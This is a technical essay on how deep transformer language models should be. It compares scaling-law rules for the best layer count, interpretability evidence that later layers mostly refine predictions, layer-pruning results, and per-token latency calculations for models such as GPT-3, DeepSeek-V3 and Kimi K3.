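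Llama 3.1 405B is a good example because Meta trained it on about 38 tokens per parameter, close to the 36 that the Chinchilla fit recommends. It has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and an aspect ratio of 130. By the formula, the best shape for its size would have had about 202 layers and a width of about 12,900. The actual shape raises the reducible loss by about 3%, which is about 0.003 nats (the unit of loss, based on natural logarithms) out of a total loss of nearly 1.9. Meta would have needed about 20% more compute to lower the loss by that much without changing the shape. These estimates are extrapolations, since the Chinchilla runs used far smaller models and different text.

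### How the formula does against real runs

The Chinchilla models all have shapes fairly near the predicted best, so they provide little evidence about extreme ones. When Liu and Gore let the powers of width and depth vary in the fit, they got 0.87 for width and a less certain 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth. Both are close to the assumed value of 1.

Kaplan's 6-layer model provides an outside check on the formula. With the Chinchilla constants, the formula predicts that this model's loss is about 0.29 nats higher than the 48-layer model's, a gap of more than 10% of the total loss. The measured gap was under 3%. The two sets of experiments used different text, but a discrepancy this large suggests that very shallow models do better than the formula predicts.

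*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) reports a more direct test using 30 models of various shapes, including five with about a billion parameters. The table compares their measured losses with the formula's predictions, both relative to the best model.

| Layers | Width | Aspect ratio | Measured gap (nats) | Gap by Liu and Gore's formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,560 | 213 | 0.026 | 0.060 |
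| 24 | 1,792 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | 1,280 | 27 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 64 | 1,152 | 18 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 80 | 1,024 | 13 | 0.157 | 0.073 |

The best shape has an aspect ratio of 75, and at 3 billion parameters the best has 61, so the formula's 64 holds up well. The middle of the range is also as flat as predicted, with the losses at 12, 24 and 48 layers all within 0.03 nats. At the edges, however, the measured curve is lopsided. Having too few layers raises the loss less than the formula predicts, and having too many raises it about twice as much as predicted.

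The steep rise in loss for deep, narrow models may be partly due to how they were trained. Fahim and Karim used the same learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights) for every shape, and deep, narrow models may have needed a different one. They acknowledge that better methods for stabilising deep models could increase the best depth. The same problem may explain their result at 7 billion parameters, where a 64-layer model's loss was 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model's, although the formula predicts nearly equal losses. However, they trained each model only once, and the deeper one had 7% fewer parameters.

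### Rules that disagree about large models

The derivation in *The Depth Delusion* doesn't imply the paper's better-known claim that the best depth grows only as C^0.12, where C is training compute, while the best width grows as C^0.34. If the claim were true, developers would have a strong reason to stop adding layers.

Fahim and Karim's derivation starts from a loss that depends on depth and width only through the product L·d², which is proportional to the number of parameters. Minimising this loss over depth and width gives one equation for each. Multiplying the first equation by L and the second by d/2 makes them identical, so they determine the best number of parameters but not how to divide it between depth and width. The exponents also don't match the paper's final formula, which gives 0.28 for both depth and width with the values that Fahim and Karim insert.

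They also propose that a model of width d has a limit of about 2.43·ln d layers, beyond which more depth raises the loss. For GPT-3's width this gives 23 layers, so they suggest that GPT-3 is about four times too deep. Their own runs contradict this limit. At 3 billion parameters it allows about 19 layers, but the best model had 40. They also measured how quickly the training signal fades as it passes back through the layers, and those measurements fit a power of width, d^0.44, far better than a logarithm. If the limit is still 15 layers at width 512 but grows as d^0.44, it is about 61 layers for GPT-3.

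Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, reached a slow-growth rule by a sounder route. Their theory implies that stacking attention layers is so powerful that the extra layers soon exhaust what a given width can represent. A deeper model therefore pays off only if it is also much wider. To measure how much wider, they trained models with 6 to 48 layers and up to 600 million parameters, and found the width at which each depth began to lose to the next greater one. The results fit

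ln d = 5.039 + 0.0555·L,

which means that the best width doubles with every 12 or 13 extra layers. For GPT-3's size, they projected that 80 layers would be better than 96. For a trillion parameters, they projected 95 layers and a width of 30,100.

This is the only rule here that would make a depth near one hundred the natural choice for very large models. It adds just 15 layers between GPT-3's size and a trillion parameters. But the projection extends to models about 1,700 times larger than the largest one in the experiments, and the stated uncertainty of about 20% in model size at 100 layers assumes that the trend continues unchanged. No published model shape from GPT-3 through 2026 comes near a width of 30,000.

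Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, found the opposite trend. They trained byte-level models of 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth rose from 6 layers at the smallest size to 40 at the largest, roughly as N^0.46, where N is the number of parameters, while width grew only as N^0.27. Sun and colleagues explicitly decline to offer this as a rule for large models, and extending it to 100 billion parameters shows why, because such a model would need about 1,000 layers.

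The following table shows how much the rules differ. The rows for Liu and Gore, Fahim and Karim, and Sun and colleagues come from applying their fitted formulas to dense models of each size. The row for Levine and colleagues gives their published projections.

| Best number of layers | 1.3 billion parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fahim and Karim (upper limit) | 19 | 22 | 25 | 27 |
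| Levine and colleagues | 42 | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Liu and Gore | 30 | 64 | 153 | 273 |
| Sun and colleagues | 140 | 410 | 1,350 | 3,000 |
| GPT-3 family as built | 24 | 40 | 96 | – |

Levine's rule for the best depth and Liu and Gore's nearly agree at 13 billion parameters but differ almost threefold at a trillion. Experiments on small models can't easily settle which is right, because the loss curve is so flat near its minimum that slight differences in training or data can move the lowest point a long way. Among Sun and colleagues' smaller models, the best depth did not rise steadily with size. A rule fitted to these lowest points can be badly wrong for models a thousand times larger.

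McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues showed in *Gemstones* how fragile such fits are. They trained 22 models with 3 to 80 layers and up to 2 billion parameters, and used thousands of versions saved during training to estimate how fast the number of parameters should grow with compute. One fitting method gave exponents from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on which versions they included. Those exponents concern size rather than shape, but the best depth is at least as hard to estimate.

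*Gemstones* found some evidence that shape matters. For the same amount of arithmetic, the deeper models reached lower loss and made fewer errors on benchmarks than the wider ones. But they took considerably longer to train with common open-source software, so a wider model could be the better choice for a developer short of time.

### Whether equal loss means equal reasoning

All of these rules are based on a model's average loss over ordinary text. Most tokens in such text need little step-by-step computation, so two models could have almost the same loss even if the deeper one were much better at the few tokens that need a lot. If so, developers who choose a shape by its loss would underrate depth.

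Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* that the best shape for a transformer depends on the type of data. The best aspect ratio was about 5 for both images and computer-generated mathematics problems, at most a tenth of the best ratio for language. At a fixed number of parameters, reducing the ratio tenfold gives 4.6 times as many layers. A dense model with 100 billion parameters and a ratio of 5 would have almost 700 layers.

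The mathematics models had to answer without writing out any working, so they had to do nearly all of the calculation within their layers, and depth should help most in that case. Current models usually write out intermediate steps, and experiments by Li and colleagues on small transformers showed that this can replace a great deal of depth. The ratio of 5 therefore probably overstates what a model that reasons in text would need. Reasoning is probably not the whole explanation, because image models favour equal depth even though predicting the next pixel involves no obvious chain of logical steps.

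A more direct test is to compare models of different depths that have the same loss. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, using models of 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. They kept d and the attention parts the same and offset the parameters added by extra layers by shrinking the inner width of the feed-forward parts. After training the models on ordinary text, they fine-tuned them on four tasks that require combining familiar elements in new ways. One task is to translate sentences into logical formulas, where a word such as "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test.

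Deeper models did better on the new combinations. To check whether this was just a result of their lower loss, Petty and colleagues took earlier versions of the deeper models, saved when their loss had matched a shallower model's final loss, and fine-tuned them in the same way. These versions still did better than the shallower models, even though their loss before fine-tuning had been the same.

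However, on three of the four tasks, added depth stopped improving accuracy somewhere between 2 and 6 layers, at all three model sizes. Results were more erratic on the fourth task, turning active sentences into passive ones. In the logical-formula tasks, depth helped mainly with familiar words in new roles. When the test sentences had new structures, such as more deeply nested clauses, even the deepest of the largest models failed systematically. Petty and colleagues concluded that developers could make transformers shallower than usual without losing performance.

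The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. None of the four tasks needs a long chain of dependent steps, so having more than six layers may not help with them. It could help with a problem that has fifty dependent steps. The best depth for ordinary text also rose with the number of parameters, from 5 layers in the smallest class to 12 and then 24, so the two larger classes did benefit from more than six layers.

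Tests on larger models and broader benchmarks lean towards depth, but few of them are clean. McLeish and colleagues found lower benchmark error in their deeper models for the same arithmetic, which also had lower loss, so the result doesn't isolate reasoning. They also review earlier work:

- Google's Gemma team compared two models with 9 billion parameters and found that the deeper one did consistently better across benchmarks, but published few details.
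- Zuo and colleagues reported in 2025 that a deep model with 1.5 billion parameters could match or beat models with 3 and 7 billion. It combined attention with other kinds of layers, so the result may not carry over to ordinary transformers.
- Tay and colleagues found in 2022 that shape had a strong effect on performance after fine-tuning, although it had little effect on loss.
- Brown and colleagues found in the same year that shallower models sometimes beat deep ones of equal size, using transformers with separate stacks for input and output.

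These experiments give the objection some support. Depth seems to help more than the loss suggests, at least in small models and when a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. None of the experiments shows how much more it helps at 100 billion parameters, and the largest models compared were less than a tenth of that size.

### How many depths the loss would allow

For a dense model with 100 billion parameters, Liu and Gore's 5% band runs from about 64 layers to about 275, which corresponds to aspect ratios between about 180 and 20. Of the sixteen models from GPT-2 XL to Kimi K3.1 Pro with published widths, fourteen fall inside that range of aspect ratios. The exceptions, Gopher and MT-NLG, both from 2021, are slightly too wide. The comparison is rougher for mixtures of experts, because Liu and Gore expect these designs to change the formula's constants, especially the one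 for depth.

Within the band, thirteen of the sixteen models are wider for their depth than the predicted best ratio of 64, and only GPT-2 XL, Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.5 are narrower. If developers cared only about loss and missed the best shape by small amounts, we would expect more models on the deep side. In Fahim and Karim's runs, having too many layers raised the loss more than having too few, which could explain part of the imbalance. The time that each layer adds could also explain part of it.

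Loss alone is no reason to stop at one hundred layers. For a dense model of GPT-3's size, trained on the right amount of text, the formula predicts a reducible loss about 2.4% above the lowest possible with 100 layers and about 0.9% above it with 200.

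## What the later layers of trained models do

Each extra layer helps less as a model gets deeper. With the constant that Liu and Gore fitted to the Chinchilla runs, adding an eleventh layer at the same width lowers the loss by about 0.027 nats, while adding a hundred-and-first lowers it by 0.0003. Researchers who examined the internals of trained models found that most of the later layers make small corrections to a partly formed prediction and depend little on one another, which probably explains the diminishing returns.

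### Three ways to use more layers

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three accounts of what a model's layers do. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands is the".

Under composition, later layers use the results of earlier ones. For example, a model can find the currency used at Mount Fuji by retrieving "Japan" in one layer and using that to retrieve "yen" in a later one. The second lookup depends on the first, so a longer chain of such lookups needs more layers.

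Under smooth refinement, the layers move the token's vector from input to output in short, straight steps that approximate one continuous curve. A deeper model takes shorter steps and follows the same curve more closely.

Under averaging, many layers approximate the same correction, each with its own error. Their outputs add up in the residual stream, where the errors partly cancel, as they do in an average of repeated measurements. These layers don't depend on each other's results, so they could in principle run in parallel.

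Smooth refinement and averaging each predict how fast the loss falls as depth L grows. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error in the final vector, so each predicted rate follows from how that error depends on L.

- With averaging, each layer supplies 1/L of the total correction, so its own error is proportional to 1/L. Independent errors partly cancel, and L of them add up to only √L times a single one. The total error is √L/L = 1/√L, and the loss falls as 1/L.
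- With smooth refinement, each layer covers 1/L of the path. The path's direction changes by an amount proportional to 1/L over that stretch, so a straight step misses by about 1/L². If the misses are independent, they add up to √L/L² = 1/L^1.5, and the loss falls as 1/L³.

Doubling the depth would therefore halve the part of the loss that depends on depth if the layers are averaging, and cut it to an eighth if they are doing smooth refinement. There is no general law for composition, because the gain from added depth depends on how many dependent steps the data require.

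Liu and colleagues checked both laws on small networks with 6 to 48 layers, which they trained to imitate a 128-layer "teacher" network. The exponent rose to about 3 late in training when all the teacher's layers had the same weights, which makes its path smooth. It stayed close to 1 when each teacher layer had its own random weights.

### Evidence for averaging

Liu and colleagues estimated the exponent for language models from 203 data points from the Chinchilla runs, after leaving out the 40 with the highest losses. They fitted separate terms for width, depth and training text, and found that the depth term falls as L to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. If the first and last layers are not counted, because they behave differently from the rest, the exponent is 1.1 ± 0.2. Both values are consistent with averaging and far from 3. Liu and Gore's similar exponent comes from the same family of runs, so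 it isn't independent confirmation.

An exponent near 1 doesn't rule out smooth refinement, which also gives that exponent when training is incomplete. In the small networks, this happened when the teacher's predictions were sharply peaked, which slowed learning. Liu and colleagues therefore also examined how the vectors change inside models from three open families, Pythia, Qwen-2.5 and OPT.

In a 24-layer Pythia model processing about two million tokens of web text, the first and last layers each turned each token's vector by close to 90 degrees. The layers in between turned it by much smaller and roughly equal angles for 99.6% of tokens. The vectors for the remaining 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early. If the layers worked by composition, the vectors for easy tokens should often stop changing early while those for hard tokens continue to change, but hardly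 any stopped early. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the vector less, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Successive layers also pushed the vector in largely unrelated directions, whereas they would push it in similar directions if it followed a smooth path.

Liu and colleagues conclude that averaging is the most likely explanation but don't rule out other mechanisms. They allow for a weaker kind of composition, in which layers form groups, each group does one step, and the layers within a group average out each other's errors. For example, they blanked out the words "The Space Needle" in a prompt that should lead a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model to answer "Seattle", then restored one internal vector at a time. Restoring a vector in either of two separate groups of layers could bring back the answer. The earlier group seemed to retrieve facts about the building, and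 the later one to pick out the city. If extra layers only enlarge such groups, a model can become much deeper without doing more steps in sequence.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, studied where averaging might come from. They trained simplified transformers to find the two items in a list most similar to a query and average their labels. With ordinary attention, the error fell as 1/L towards a floor for every type of data they tried. With a linear version, which can't focus on a few relevant items, it stopped falling after one or two layers. For the ordinary version the error is exactly

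error = C + (A − C)/L,

where A is the average squared error of one layer's prediction and C is the part that the layers' errors have in common. More layers shrink only the second term.

The main experiments provide little evidence about whether real models rely more on averaging than on composition, because Peng and colleagues designed the layers to read the same fixed context in parallel. They saw similar signs of a 1/L law in versions closer to standard transformers.

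### What skipping a layer changes

A more direct way to look for composition is to disable a layer and see which later layers this affects. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) did this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. The conference version adds OLMo 2, a third open model family, and reaches the same conclusions. Most of the main results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

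Csordás and colleagues first compared the size of each layer's output with the size of the residual stream. The ratio was steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and recovered only in the last few layers. Towards the end of the first half, layers tended to erase information from the stream, while layers in the second half mostly strengthened what was already there.

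Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, yet it changed the model's prediction of the next token about as much. The late layers thus do necessary work, but largely independently of one another. When the researchers skipped a second-half layer only for earlier tokens, almost nothing changed for the tokens that followed. The late layers were therefore not computing intermediate results for use by later tokens through attention.

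A tool called the logit lens applies the model's final matrix to a vector from partway up the stack, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. From about the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, these early predictions begin to converge on the final one. The second half of the layers seems to adjust the probabilities of candidate tokens that the first half has already found.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether deeper models compute anything that shallower ones don't. They trained linear maps to predict the internal vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. The larger model appears to stretch a similar computation over more layers, though this result comes from a single pair of models.

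Qwen 3 32B is an exception to this pattern. Its early layers mostly collect information independently, and the model starts to combine it at around layer 40. Depth also helps overall. Among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, deeper ones scored higher even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for width.

Another common measure, the similarity of the vectors at different layers, can greatly exaggerate how much depth goes unused. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) converts this similarity into a single score for each of sixteen language models. The models with 7 billion parameters or more have 32 to 64 layers but scored only between 1.15 and 2.30. These scores don't mean that the models use only about two layers, because each vector contains the outputs of all the layers below it, so neighbouring vectors are bound to be similar. Even if every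 layer wrote something completely different, a model with L layers would score 2L/(L+1), which is 1.97 for 64 layers.

### Deleting and reordering layers

Several groups found in 2024 that they could delete layers from trained models with little effect on performance. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) reviews this work, including ShortGPT, which removed many middle layers with limited loss. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, though its performance on mathematics fell. Lad and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring layers also does little harm, except at the two ends of the stack.

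Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* how much such results depend on the test. They removed a quarter of the layers from several small models and retrained the pruned models on answers written by the original ones. Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its original score on classification tests, but only 63% on tasks that required a written answer.

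Pruning hurt performance most in mathematics. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining all of its weights on the same kind of problem brought it back to 51.5% at best. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Removing just one middle layer from Llama made it worse at simple arithmetic such as (7 + 5) − 6, even though it had to produce only one token.

The trained model clearly depends on these layers, but the task may not need so many. A model trained from the start with fewer layers might learn to do the same sums in fewer steps.

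Changing the order of layers is a more specific test of composition, since a layer that needs another's result has to come after it. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared swapping two layers with overwriting one with a copy of the other. In these tests, swapping never disturbed the model's predictions more than overwriting did, and the gap between the two effects grew during training in the two Pythia models Garcia followed. Nearby layers thus seem to do different work, and their order seems to matter less than that difference. If the layers were purely averaging, their content would be nearly interchangeable too, so calling them all "similar" is probably an overstatement. Some may do different jobs in parallel, which also adds few serial steps.

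Layer order matters more in some other transformers. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports that shuffling the layers of models that make predictions from tabular data cut their accuracy from 81% to 65%. Shuffling all the layers is a bigger change than swapping two, so this result isn't directly comparable to results from swaps.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

If models used their later layers mainly for difficult problems, tests on easy text would underrate those layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a "depth score", which rises when later layers have more influence. They computed it for mathematics problems at several difficulty levels and for questions that require different numbers of lookups, with 20 examples per level. The score didn't rise with difficulty in either set. However, it measures only a layer's effect on later tokens, so it would not detect a chain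 of steps carried out entirely at the token where the model gives its answer.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the search to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used three definitions of the layer where a model switches from computing to refining. The table gives the results for the 64-layer Qwen 2.5 32B on everyday-language questions (HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and contest mathematics (AIME).

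| Sign that refining has begun | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers begin to strengthen existing information | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Early prediction has moved most of the way to the final one | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Top candidates begin to overlap with the final ones | 61 | 59 | 60 |

None of the three measures clearly increases with difficulty, but their estimates of how much of the stack is computing range from about two thirds to nearly all of it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures based on early predictions are somewhat unstable. They also found no increase in models trained to write long chains of thought, which suggests that those models reason better because they write more steps.

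Averages over whole answers can hide the tokens that depend on later layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that models settle on punctuation and words such as "the" in earlier layers than on nouns and verbs. In an answer such as "New York City", the first token takes more layers than the next two. A solution to a contest problem contains many easy tokens. Because the model writes out its working, a harder problem may need more tokens but no more steps at any one of them.

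*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this difficulty by requiring one-token answers. Its problems describe a chain of 2 to 10 family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and ask how two of the people are related. In several larger models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers to easy problems began to appear several layers earlier than answers to hard ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. After Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, the connection between difficulty and depth became clearer, but these models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training.

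However, models don't always use more sequential steps to answer questions with more links. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the final answer to a multi-step question can often be read from earlier layers than the intermediate answers it should depend on, and that this becomes more common as the number of steps grows. Models may be taking shortcuts, such as associating Mount Fuji directly with the yen without first identifying Japan.

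### Training or design

Current models may leave depth unused because their training does little to encourage its use, or because a standard stack of layers makes long chains of computation hard to learn. The difference matters for forecasts because better training could lengthen these chains without adding layers.

Several experiments suggest that training affects how much a model uses its later layers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, all of them, including standard transformers, used more layers for calculations with more steps. The effect was stronger when the models didn't also have to learn to predict the questions. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on similar problems changed little, so the effects of the original training may be hard to undo. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) describes models that start with few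 layers and gain more during training. These models relied on their late layers more than ordinary models did, most of all in mathematics.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a failure that a shortage of layers can't explain. Models had to work out, without writing anything down, a person's birth year from a statement that they were born in the same year as someone else. This takes two lookups, far fewer than the number of layers in an 8-billion-parameter model. Yet models of that size barely learned to do it in a trillion tokens of training, and only late in training.

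Other evidence points to the design. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 versions of protein-sequence models trained with several objectives. Useful computation was again often concentrated in some layers, while the rest made small refinements. The usual placement of normalisation, which rescales each layer's input, may also weaken the late layers. The two explanations are compatible, because a design can permit long chains and still make them hard to learn.

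A clean test would train standard transformers of several depths, with equal width and the same data, on problems with a known number of dependent steps and one-token answers. If extra layers only average out errors, deeper models should make fewer mistakes on chains of familiar length but not solve longer ones. If the longest chain a model can solve grows with depth once the training data reward solving longer chains, ordinary training is the main cause of the unused depth. If that length stops growing while a different architecture trained on the same data continues to improve, the standard design is the cause of the limit. Curth and colleagues came fairly close to such a test, but their deepest models have 48 layers and differ in many ways besides depth.

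In today's models, the number of steps that build on each other may be far below the layer count. The full count is still the safe bound on how many steps of reasoning a model can do without writing them down, because measurements on typical text don't show how many layers it could use on the problems that need them most.

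## What each extra layer costs in time

A layer that makes only a small correction to the prediction takes as long to run as any other. According to the second premise, this keeps models shallow because every added layer makes users wait longer for each token. The evidence for this is good for text generation but much weaker for training, where chips process many texts at once and can keep nearly all the layers in use.

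### Where the time for one token goes

To generate a token, the chips have to read every active weight from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. GPT-3's 175 billion weights fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so a single H100 with enough memory would need 104 milliseconds per token. On one chip, a deep model and a shallow model with the same number of weights would take about equally long.

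Tensor parallelism speeds this up, because each chip reads only its share of every layer's matrices. But the chips have to exchange partial results in every layer, and none of them can continue until it has the sum. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a simple formula for this:

time per token = L · r · t + (time for a chip to read its share of the weights)

Here r is the number of exchanges per layer and t is how long each one takes. With a few chips, two exchanges per layer are enough. With many chips, engineers have to split the matrices along both rows and columns, which requires four exchanges.

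Exchanges also become slower as more chips take part. In Erdil's simplest model, n chips share the work, about √n of them take part in each exchange, and the exchange takes 2(√n − 1) microseconds. For GPT-3 on 42 H100s, this gives:

- **Exchanges:** 96 × 4 × 2(√42 − 1) microseconds, or about 4.2 milliseconds.
- **Reading weights:** 104/42, or about 2.5 milliseconds.
- **Total:** 6.7 milliseconds, or roughly 150 tokens per second.

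No other number of chips gives a shorter total time. With 84, each chip would finish reading in half the time, but the slower exchanges would raise the total to 7.5 milliseconds. Even with an unlimited budget, a developer could not make GPT-3 run faster on this hardware without changing the model or the method.

Erdil shows that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly as L·d^(2/3), where L is the number of layers and d is the width. A developer can quadruple the number of parameters by doubling the width, which makes each token take about 1.6 times as long, or by quadrupling the depth, which makes each token take four times as long.

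This added time can explain why developers choose fewer layers than they would if they considered only the loss. The table gives the results of Erdil's formula for dense models of GPT-3's size with different shapes. The last column gives the training compute each shape needs to reach the same loss, according to Liu and Gore's formula.

| Layers | Shortest time per token | Tokens per second | Training compute for equal loss |
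|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4.3 ms | 232 | 3.3× |
| 96 | 6.7 ms | 149 | 1.2× |
| 153 (lowest loss) | 9.0 ms | 112 | 1× |
| 306 | 13.7 ms | 73 | 1.4× |

With 96 layers instead of 153, the model generates text in 25% less time and needs about a fifth more training compute. Going from 96 layers to 48 saves another 36% of the time but takes about 2.7 times as much compute. At this size, a developer who cares about speed has a good reason to reduce the depth to about one hundred layers, but little reason to go much lower. Both formulas are rough, and Kaplan's 6-layer model did better than Liu and Gore's formula predicts, so the penalty for 48 layers may be smaller.

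Erdil checked his model against Google's measurements of three PaLM models. If depth grows as the fourth root of the number of parameters, the shortest time should grow as the square root of that number. Starting from the 4 milliseconds Google measured for the 8-billion-parameter model, this predicts 11 milliseconds at 62 billion parameters and 33 at 540 billion. Google measured 13 and 32. The larger PaLM models are both deeper and wider, so the agreement doesn't show how much of the time comes from depth.

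### Depth and width measured separately

Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, varied depth and width one at a time on an A100 GPU. Generation time rose linearly with the number of layers, while extra width slowed only the larger models. They also found that MiniCPM-1B generated text more slowly than Qwen 2.5 14B, which has more than ten times as many parameters.

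They then trained three models of similar size, with 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights in their layers, on the same 30 billion tokens.

| Layers | Width | Time to generate 256 tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2,048 | 3.61 s | 52% |
| 16 | 2,560 | 2.57 s | 52% |
| 12 | 3,072 | 1.96 s | 52% |

Each layer adds about 0.14 seconds, and only about 0.3 seconds of the total doesn't depend on depth. The 12-layer model is 1.8 times as fast as the 24-layer one and equally accurate on average. But the tests mostly measure knowledge, reading and common sense, so they might not reveal a loss of multi-step reasoning.

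The absolute times reflect the software more than the hardware. The 24-layer model took 14 milliseconds per token, while an A100 can read its weights, at two bytes each, in about 2 milliseconds. Most of the remaining time probably went into starting each layer's many small operations one after another. In the same comparison, OPT-1.3B, which has the same depth and width, took only 2.55 seconds. Better software can therefore make each layer faster, but the model still has to run its layers in order.

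### DeepSeek's 61 layers on two networks

In mixtures of experts, the experts sit on many different chips, and each layer has to send every token's vector to the right ones and collect the results. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, calculated how fast their own company's model could run if these transfers were the only limit:

1. Each chip handles 32 tokens at a time, and each token goes to nine experts, eight selected ones and one that all tokens share.
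2. A token's vector has about 7,000 numbers. The chips send each number out as one byte and return it as two.
3. One round trip therefore moves 32 × 9 × 7,000 × 3 bytes, or about 6 megabytes. A network link that carries 50 gigabytes per second needs 121 microseconds for this.
4. The chips alternate between two groups of tokens, so that one group can compute while the other's vectors travel. The network has to carry both groups in turn, which takes 242 microseconds per layer.
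5. For 61 layers, the total is 14.8 milliseconds per token, or 67 tokens per second.

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 system connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second. The same formula gives 6.7 microseconds for a round trip and 0.82 milliseconds for the whole pass, or about 1,200 tokens per second.

A 122-layer version of DeepSeek's model would take twice as long at the same width. If it instead had the same number of parameters, each layer would be narrower by a factor of √2 and send less data, so the time would rise by only 41%.

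| | 61 layers | 122 layers, same width | 122 layers, same parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s network | 14.8 ms | 29.5 ms | 20.9 ms |
| 900 GB/s network | 0.82 ms | 1.64 ms | 1.16 ms |

In this calculation, the transfer time depends on how many experts each token visits, not on the total number of experts. DeepSeek could therefore give V4-Pro more experts per layer than V3 without adding to the transfer time, whereas adding layers would have slowed every token down. V4-Pro also selects fewer experts for each token, so it sends about a fifth less data per token.

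The faster network doesn't necessarily remove the objection to depth. Zhao and colleagues call its estimated time of under 2 milliseconds for 122 layers purely theoretical. The estimate counts only the volume of data and leaves out the fixed delay in every exchange, which doesn't shrink when the link carries more bytes per second. Based on NVIDIA's own software, Erdil puts this delay at 6.8 microseconds or more for the exchanges that add up partial results, which is as long as the entire round trip in the calculation for the faster network.

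Measured speeds on recent hardware are much lower than the theoretical ones. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, worked with Moonshot AI to prepare Kimi K3 for release. On eight of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, K3 generated 112.5 tokens per second for a single request. That is 8.9 milliseconds per token, or 96 microseconds for each of its 93 layers. The theoretical figure for DeepSeek-V3 on the fast network is 13 microseconds per layer. K3 is a bigger model and the setups differ, but the gap suggests that delays unrelated to data volume still take up most of the time. The developers started at 44.3 tokens per second and needed 15 optimisations to reach 112.5.

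These speeds matter only if someone wants the fastest possible answer. In the setup that produces the most text per chip, each K3 user receives 18.7 tokens per second, because the chips work on many requests together. Each token then takes 53 milliseconds, six times as long as when the chips handle a single request. Much of that time comes from the total amount of work, which depends more on the number of active parameters than on the number of layers. Depth therefore matters more for fast services than for cheap ones.

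### Guessing several tokens at once

Developers can also speed up generation by drafting, which produces more than one token per pass through the layers. A small extra module guesses the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in a single pass, just as it processes a prompt. It keeps the guesses before the first one that differs from its own choice and discards the rest.

DeepSeek-V3's drafting module has only one layer and predicts one token ahead. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of its predictions are correct. Each pass therefore yields 1.8 to 1.9 tokens on average, which fits the 1.8-fold speed-up they measured. A more ambitious drafting method raised Kimi K3's speed nearly fourfold, from 112.5 to about 423 tokens per second.

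Drafting speeds up generation at any given depth, but extra layers still slow it down. Each checking pass goes through the whole stack, so doubling the time of a pass roughly halves the speed. The gains from drafting are also uneven, because guesses fail most often when the next token is hard to predict. In a long calculation, generation may have to wait for a full pass at exactly the points where the result was uncertain.

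Another remedy is to reduce the number of exchanges per layer. Google's PaLM computes the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, from the same input, which can cut the exchanges from four to two. In Erdil's formula, PaLM's 118 layers then involve 236 exchanges per token, so its chips must wait at fewer points than GPT-3's, whose 96 layers involve 384. The drawback is a shorter chain of reasoning steps, since the feed-forward part can no longer use the attention output from the same layer.

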